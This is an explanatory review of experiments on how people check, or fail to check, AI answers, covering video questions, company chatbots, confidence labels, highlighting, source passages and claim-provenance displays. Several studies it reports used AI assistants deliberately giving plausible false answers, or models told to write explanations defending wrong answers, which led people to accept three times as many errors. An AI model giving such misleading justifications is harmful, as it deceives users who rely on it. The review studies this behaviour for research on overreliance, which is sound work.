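Checking an answer about a video takes longer than checking one about a text, because the viewer can't skim for a phrase. Møller, Pierri and colleagues (2026), in *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content*, asked 917 people questions about short news and history videos, such as clips about the 2025 robbery at the Louvre. Some had only the videos, while others could also ask an AI assistant about them. For some of those with an assistant, the assistant gave correct answers in the first two rounds and plausible but false ones in the third.

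When people didn't watch the relevant part of the video, the false answers reduced their accuracy to about 20%. People without an assistant who also skipped that part of the longer videos were right about half the time. In the third round, people with the deceptive assistant skipped the relevant part for 45% of questions about short videos and 60% of questions about longer ones. Their average confidence stayed at about 4.5 out of 5, the same as everyone else's.

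People who watched the relevant part were almost as accurate as those who had no assistant, with a gap of 9 points for short videos and 5 for longer ones. But this group includes people who never asked the assistant anything and so had no AI answer to check, which means the result may overstate how well checking works.

A better sign of checking is how often people asked the assistant and then watched the relevant part of the video. The rate rose from 7.9% with the helpful assistant to 15.7% with the deceptive one for short videos, and from 9.9% to 13.8% for longer videos. Some people evidently noticed something was wrong, but most didn't.

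The two rounds of correct answers probably made people less careful, and the study can't separate that effect from the difficulty of checking a video. But this sequence is realistic, because a good product is right most of the time, so most of its errors come after a run of correct answers.

### Advice from an organization's own chatbot

Someone who asks an airline's chatbot about a refund has a further reason not to check, because the airline ought to know its own rules. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed the evidence on chatbots that companies, hospitals, schools and governments offer to the public. They point out that people use these chatbots to get something done, and aren't thinking about whether each statement is true.

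The review distinguishes between suspecting that an answer might be wrong, checking it, and acting on it, which studies often merge. A person can suspect an error and still not check, or check and miss it. All 18 studies the review compared looked at whether people relied on the AI, but only six looked at checking and two at suspicion. When a control reduces overreliance, researchers therefore usually can't tell which of these steps it changed.

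Few of the studies involved a real organization's chatbot, so it is unclear whether a familiar logo makes people check less. No study compared topics, for example by testing whether the same people check a medical answer more carefully than one about opening hours.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a customer relied on misleading information from the airline's chatbot, although the correct information was elsewhere on the airline's website. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was a separate entity and held the airline responsible, even though the customer could have found the error by checking. The ruling fits the evidence that people rarely check, and it supports the view that companies should be responsible for what their AI tells people.

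### Professionals who should have checked

Blanchard and colleagues note that courts in several countries have penalized lawyers for filing documents with citations that an AI invented. The courts faulted the lawyers for not verifying their work and did not accept the tool's error as an excuse.

The cost of checking does not easily explain these cases. Suppose looking up a case takes $25 worth of a lawyer's time and always reveals whether it exists, while filing an invented one costs $5,000 in penalties and lost business. Checking is then worthwhile whenever the chance that the case is invented is above 0.5%. The real chance can be far higher. *GhostCite* (2026) tested 13 language models in 40 areas of computer science and found that the models invented between 14% and 95% of their citations. Legal research tools that retrieve real cases should do much better, but a lawyer using a general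 chatbot would need a very good reason to skip the check. The most likely explanations are that these lawyers greatly underestimated the error rate or assumed that a colleague had checked.

Book publishing had a similar failure when Rosenbaum's *The Future of Truth* (2026) went to print with invented quotations. A quotation is one of the easier things to verify, since a search for its exact words will often find the original if there is one.

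Researchers also skip checks. In a *GhostCite* survey with 94 valid responses, 41.5% admitted to copying reference entries into their papers without checking them. This habit doesn't require AI, but it lets an invented reference spread from paper to paper, and the reference looks more credible because someone has already cited it.

These court cases don't measure how often professionals fail to check, because they include only the invented citations that a lawyer filed and someone noticed, not those that lawyers found and deleted before filing. A rising number of cases could mean that lawyers are checking less, that more of them are using AI, or that judges and opponents have become better at spotting inventions. The cases do show that training, high stakes and a professional duty to verify are not always enough to make people check, so it would be unwise to expect more checking from people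 asking AI everyday questions.

### What would settle the question

The main gap in the evidence is that people have always chosen for themselves whether to check. Researchers could close this gap by randomly prompting some people to open the source. Suppose the prompt raises the share of wrong answers that people check from 25% to 50% and lowers the share they accept from 75% to 70%. For every 100 wrong answers, people would then check 25 more and accept five fewer, so one in five of the extra checks would have prevented an error.

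That calculation assumes the prompt works only by making people check, but it might also make them suspicious. Giving another group the same prompt with no links to open would show how much effect suspicion has by itself. The researchers would also need to record how often people reject correct answers and track visits to pages that weren't cited.

The test should use a realistic error rate, so it needs many participants. Detecting a fall from 75% to 70% takes about 1,250 wrong answers in each group. If 5% of the answers are wrong and each person sees 20, each group needs about 1,250 people, several times as many as in the whole Kim experiment. A search company could collect that many answers in minutes.

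The most useful thing to vary would be whether a wrong answer conflicts with the linked page or repeats a mistake on it. If checking helps only when the answer conflicts with the page, users are spending about a minute per attempt to catch errors that a groundedness checker can catch, and a company could automate most of that work. If people also catch mistakes that come from the page, because they know something about the subject or notice that the site is unreliable, they contribute something that the software can't, and it is worth making checks easier for them.

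## Whether confidence labels and evidence displays change decisions

A company can help people judge an answer by labeling how certain it is or by putting the evidence next to the claim. Both can change people's opinion of an answer. Fewer experiments have recorded what people then did with the answer, and their results depend largely on whether the label or evidence revealed an error in it.

### How people read a confidence label

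*When Should I Trust This?*, published in October 2026 by Greta Warren and colleagues, several of them at Meta, reports the largest experiment on labels. The researchers first interviewed eight chatbot users. All eight wanted to know how confident the chatbot was, but they disagreed about what a figure such as 85% would mean. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right, others as the share of the answer that was accurate. One thought high confidence meant the chatbot had already double-checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to.

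In May 2025, Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 American adults who used a chatbot at least once a month. They found that 94.7% checked answers some of the time, 3.9% never did, and 1.4% always did, by their own account. The 94.7% figure doesn't show how often people check, because it includes anyone who checks even one answer in fifty. Asking the chatbot for its confidence was among the least common ways of checking, well behind searching the web and looking at the sources.

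The experiment followed in June 2025 with 5,151 people. Each saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block, or the dose of labetalol, a blood pressure drug. Some answers were wrong. The wrong labetalol answer gave a starting dose of 500 mg twice a day instead of 100 mg. Some screenshots had no label. The others had a high or low confidence label, the same label in a speech bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%), icons for the sources, or those icons with a sentence about how much the sources agreed.

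People rated right answers 3.78 out of 5 for accuracy and wrong ones 3.63. The type of label made little difference to these ratings. Trust was lowest with percentages, although most of the interviewees preferred them.

On a five-point scale, answers labeled "high confidence" scored 3.77 and those labeled "low confidence" scored 3.62. The label changed the ratings about as much as the truth of the answer did. The researchers gave both labels to right and wrong answers, and found no sign that the label's effect depended on whether the answer was right. A wrong answer labeled "high confidence" would therefore score about the same as a right one labeled "low confidence". Labels that were always accurate would roughly double the gap between right and wrong answers, to about 0.3 points, which is still small.

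The researchers then told people whether the answer was right. Trust fell by 1.4 points if it was wrong and rose by 0.5 if it was right, and the type of label no longer mattered. On average, trust fell by 0.57 points among people who had seen a high-confidence label and by 0.41 among those who had seen a low-confidence one. Warren and colleagues suggest that companies should err on the side of understating confidence. That protects the product's reputation, but in ordinary use nobody tells people afterwards whether the answer was right, so the ratings people gave before they were told are a better guide to what labels do.

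The participants saw only a picture of a source, so they couldn't open it, and they had no decision to make. Someone who rates the labetalol answer 3.6 out of 5 might still call a pharmacist before taking the drug. The experiment is good evidence that labels have little effect on first impressions, but it measured only opinions, so it doesn't show what people would do.

### Highlighting the doubtful words

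In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) recorded the decisions of 192 people who saw an AI's answers to eight hard medical questions. Half the answers were wrong. One group saw a single uncertainty score for each answer. A second saw a diagram of the AI's reasoning with a score for each step. A third saw the answer with its words shaded in red, darker where the model had assigned a lower probability. A fourth saw no scores or shading. Everyone could open links and search the web before deciding.

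Shading the words raised people's agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0%. Agreement rose by about six points on both right and wrong answers, so people were no better at telling them apart. The other two displays didn't clearly change agreement, and none of the three improved accuracy, which was between 62% and 66% in every group. People who saw the diagram also checked less. They searched the web for 25% of the questions, compared with 34% for people who saw no scores, and opened fewer links. They may have treated the diagram as a substitute for looking things up.

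One likely reason for the failure is that a word can be improbable without being false. When a model is split between "begins" and "starts", the harmless word it produces is marked red, while a falsehood that it would repeat every time stays unmarked. *SpanUQ* (2026), which describes a method for estimating uncertainty in parts of an answer, warns that readers may assume someone has checked the unmarked text.

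Highlighting worked better in *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023). In that randomized experiment, a simple color code for possibly wrong information made people much more likely to spot errors and improved their decisions, with most other measures unchanged. The color probably marked the errors more often than the shading did in the medical experiment. Shoppers may also find it easier to act on a doubtful product detail than on a doubtful medical claim.

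A third experiment shows that highlighting can have a drawback. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024), 400 people answered logic questions from the US law school admission test, saw advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. About half the advice was wrong. The table covers only cases where a person's first answer differed from the advice. The last column gives d′, which is higher when people are better at telling right advice from wrong.

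| Form of the advice | Right advice adopted | Wrong advice rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 44% | 0.3 |
| With a disclaimer | 71% | 56% | 0.7 |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 62% | 0.4 |
| Argument given, answer left unstated | 58% | 63% | 0.5 |

Highlighting led people to reject 18 more of every 100 pieces of wrong advice, but also 14 more of every 100 pieces of right advice. If the two mistakes are equally bad, highlighting does more good than harm only when the AI is wrong in more than 44% of disagreements. For leaving the answer unstated, the threshold is 30%. The increases in rejected right advice could be due to chance, but a company shouldn't assume they are zero. Both methods also took more time. In a second task, estimating how many objects were in a picture, the time people spent on the advice, relative to the time they spent on their first answer, was nearly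 twice as high when they had to work out the final figure themselves.

The disclaimer reminding people to verify the information worked best on the logic questions. The case against standing warnings may still hold, because each person saw only four pieces of advice, too few to start ignoring the notice, and Bo and colleagues expect the effect to wear off. In the estimation task, the disclaimer made people less likely to adopt the AI's exact figure when it was worse than their own, but it didn't clearly improve their judgment overall.

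### Answering before seeing the advice

Everyone in that experiment answered before seeing the AI's answer, so it didn't test the effect of answering first. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), making people commit to an answer before they see the AI's has reduced overreliance more reliably than explanations have, at least in single decisions. But when 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent, three methods of this general kind failed to reduce the AI's influence, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

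Having people answer before they see the advice takes longer, since they do the task once alone and again with the advice. They also reject more correct advice, as in the earlier experiment that Vasconcelos and colleagues describe, perhaps because they defend the answer they have already given.

A related method is to show only part of the AI's solution and leave the person to finish it. In an experiment that *AI Watchdog* cites, this reduced reliance on wrong answers compared with giving no explanation, but showing the whole solution reduced it more. A complete solution gives the reader more places to notice a mistake.

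### Source passages and AI-written explanations

Irons and colleagues compared ways of helping people check answers that an AI had extracted from articles about threatened animals. The 162 participants each judged 15 answers, about 30% of which were wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and a third saw an AI-written explanation.

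The reported rates of accuracy and acceptance make it possible to work out roughly how each group treated right and wrong answers.

| Aid | Seconds per correct judgment | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 9% | 26% |
| Three source paragraphs | 33.0 | 16% | 19% |
| AI-written explanation | 25.4 | 2% | 60% |

The explanations saved the most time, but people who read them accepted three times as many wrong answers as people who read the source paragraphs. They also rated their trust in the AI that had extracted the answers higher, at 5.4 out of 7 compared with 4.3, but they trusted the explanations no more than the other group trusted the paragraphs.

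The researchers had told the model to justify each answer, including the wrong ones, though it sometimes objected. An explanation that gave the case for and against an answer might do less harm. But when a product asks a model to explain its own answer, the model will often defend it, so the test is fairly realistic.

The source paragraphs had a drawback too, because people who used them rejected more right answers. Some paragraphs probably lacked a sentence the reader needed. People were most cautious about answers that summarized several points, which are hard to confirm from three paragraphs.

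Overall accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups, and d′ was close to 2 in all three. The aids mainly changed what people did when they were unsure. If only 5% of 1,000 answers were wrong and people behaved the same way, those with paragraphs would accept 10 wrong answers and reject about 150 right ones. Those with explanations would accept 30 wrong answers and reject about 20 right ones. A company that counted only correct decisions would therefore choose explanations, but paragraphs are the better choice for drug doses because they would let through a third as many wrong answers.

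Putting the evidence on the page also makes people more likely to read it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a fact-checking experiment in which 64% of participants opened both pieces of evidence for every claim and three people opened none. By contrast, most people in the experiment by Kim and colleagues never opened a link. The comparison is rough, because people who are asked to check facts have more reason to look at the evidence.

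### Linking a claim to the steps behind it

Many AI answers contain numbers that no web page can confirm, because the AI calculated them from a company's own data. Law, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, built a display that shows how such numbers were calculated. In their example, a chatbot reports that 31.3% of an online shop's mobile visitors from South Africa leave between adding an item to the cart and reaching the checkout. A reader who points at the number sees that the system selected mobile visits from South Africa, found that 67.3% of them added an item and 36% reached the checkout, and subtracted the second figure from the first.

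Two experiments tested the display with 90 people each. When all ten statements were correct, people rated them 2.55 with the steps and 0.93 with no explanation, on a scale from −3 (very inaccurate) to +3 (very accurate). In the second experiment, four of the ten statements were wrong.

| What people saw | Rating of correct claims | Rating of wrong claims |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 1.11 | 1.63 |
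| The program code | 2.40 | 0.03 |
| The steps, with errors in red | 2.79 | −2.17 |

Without an explanation, people rated the wrong claims slightly higher than the right ones. With the steps, they rated the right claims much higher than the wrong ones. Ratings for the right claims rose, which suggests that people didn't simply become more suspicious. This is the most favorable result for any of these aids.

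Part of the effect must come from the red marks, which appeared on all four wrong claims and on none of the right ones, and no real checker is that accurate. The program code had no marks, so it is a cleaner test of whether seeing the work helps. Showing the code lowered the rating of wrong claims by 1.6 points, although most people in that group had little or no programming experience. They still rated the wrong claims as neither accurate nor inaccurate, so many evidently hadn't found the errors.

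The steps were also already open on the screen, so people didn't have to look for them. Law and colleagues don't report how long people spent on each claim with each display, so we don't know how much time the displays added. They measured ratings instead of decisions, and caution that someone who sees that a claim is wrong may not know how to correct it.

### When trust falls but people do the same thing

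People can lose trust in an AI and still use its work as before. This seems to have happened in a test of PaperTrail, a tool that breaks an AI's answer and its source papers into single claims and matches them. The tool marks claims in the answer that the papers don't support and lists relevant claims the answer left out. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) reports the test, which involved 26 NASA researchers. Each spent about 20 minutes editing an AI's 300-word comparison of four papers on Mars missions, and about as long editing a defense of one of the papers. They used PaperTrail for one task and an ordinary display that linked sentences to source text for the other.

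Trust in the AI was 3.68 out of 7 with PaperTrail and 4.22 with the ordinary display. Reliance was 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 with the ordinary display, where 1 means that the person left the draft unchanged. This difference could easily be due to chance. PaperTrail also scored lower for usability (4.48 compared with 5.05), and several people found it slow or cluttered.

A fall in trust changes a decision only if trust drops below the level the person needs to act on the answer. Suppose someone will use any answer they think is at least 70% likely to be right. If a confidence label or evidence display lowers their estimate from 95% to 80%, they trust the answer a good deal less but still use it.

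Acting on a doubt also has to take a manageable amount of time and effort. A PaperTrail user had to read part of an unfamiliar paper and rewrite a passage before the time ran out. One user said the time limit made them depend on the AI more. Another didn't believe everything the AI wrote but "figured it was close enough to complete the task at hand". In the experiment with animal facts, by contrast, rejecting an answer took one click. People may also ignore doubts they already have. Blanchard and colleagues describe a study of 77 people working with an AI that gave some false information, in which those who overrelied most hesitated over falsehoods and then accepted them.

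Users also couldn't tell whether a warning reflected an error by the AI or a gap in PaperTrail's own analysis. When Martin-Boyle and colleagues tested the part that extracts claims from papers, it recovered 62% of the listed claims in one collection and 88% in another. If the tool misses a claim, it can mark a sentence as unsupported even though the paper supports it, and users who notice a few such mistakes have reason to disregard the other marks.

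The measure may also partly explain the result. The reliance score counts how many words people changed, whatever the changes were. In a draft with 150 counted words, correcting five false numbers lowers the score by only 0.03, while rewording a harmless paragraph lowers it much more. Nobody graded the finished texts, so the PaperTrail users may have made better edits without making more of them. The study shows that people rewrote about as much of the draft with PaperTrail as without it, but not that they accepted as many errors.

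People's actions can also change without their trust changing. Shading the words in medical answers made people agree with the AI more often, but their stated confidence in its answers barely changed (3.62 out of 5, compared with 3.58). A company that tests an aid by asking users how much they trust the product could therefore miss an effect in either direction.

### What the successful aids had in common

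The aids that helped most let people see a conflict between the answer and something they could inspect. For example, a source paragraph names Scotland when the answer says Alberta, or a calculation includes visitors of all ages when the claim is about those over 45. Similarly, with the highlighted maze routes that Vasconcelos and colleagues tested, people could see the error when a route went through a wall. A confidence label gives people nothing to check the answer against, so they can only decide how much to believe the label.

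Aids that tell people whether an answer is right are only as useful as they are accurate. The red marks on the shopping data and the AI-written explanations both influenced people strongly, but the marks were always right, while the explanations often supported a false answer. A real checker's accuracy would fall somewhere between the two, and its mistakes would matter more the more people deferred to its marks. Showing the source passage beside each mark would let people catch some of those mistakes.

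It takes effort to find the evidence, though less when it is already on the screen, and more effort to correct any error it reveals. Most interface research concentrates on finding the evidence, but PaperTrail suggests that correcting the error can be the larger obstacle. A button that replaces an unsupported sentence with the source's own wording might have changed more drafts than another panel of evidence.

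These comparisons are between experiments with different tasks and participants. No one has varied the accuracy of the marks, the presence of the passage and the effort of correcting an error in a single study, so it is uncertain how much each contributes.

### A test in a live product

The most useful experiment would randomly assign users of an existing product to different displays and record their final decisions on answers that experts had graded as right or wrong. Everyone would see the same answer text. One group would see it with ordinary links, and the others would see it with a confidence label, the source passage beside each claim, or the marks of a real groundedness checker, including its errors.

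Recording decisions is the hard part, though it is easiest where the product can observe the result, such as which weedkiller a person buys through a shopping assistant, or whether a false figure remains in a finished report. For other questions, the company could ask a random sample of users a day later what they had concluded, since asking sooner might prompt them to check the answer.

Detecting a fall in overreliance from 70% to 65% takes about 1,400 decisions on wrong answers in each group. If 5% of answers are wrong and every user gets a different one, experts would have to grade about 28,000 answers per group. The company could reduce the grading by storing 2,000 answers to common questions and showing each to many people. About 100 of the answers would be wrong, and at least 14 people in each group would need to see each wrong answer. The number of people needed would be higher than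 this because people tend to respond alike to the same mistake.

The experts should grade the answers after people have seen them, so that the company never knowingly displays a false one. The company should then correct the errors and tell the people who saw them. It should leave out urgent medical questions.

The company would also have to record how many right answers people rejected and how long they took. It would need to continue for several months, because a disclaimer that works on the first four answers may have no effect by the four-hundredth. The source passage is worth showing if people who see it still accept fewer wrong answers by then, and about as many right ones, but not if only their trust ratings have changed.
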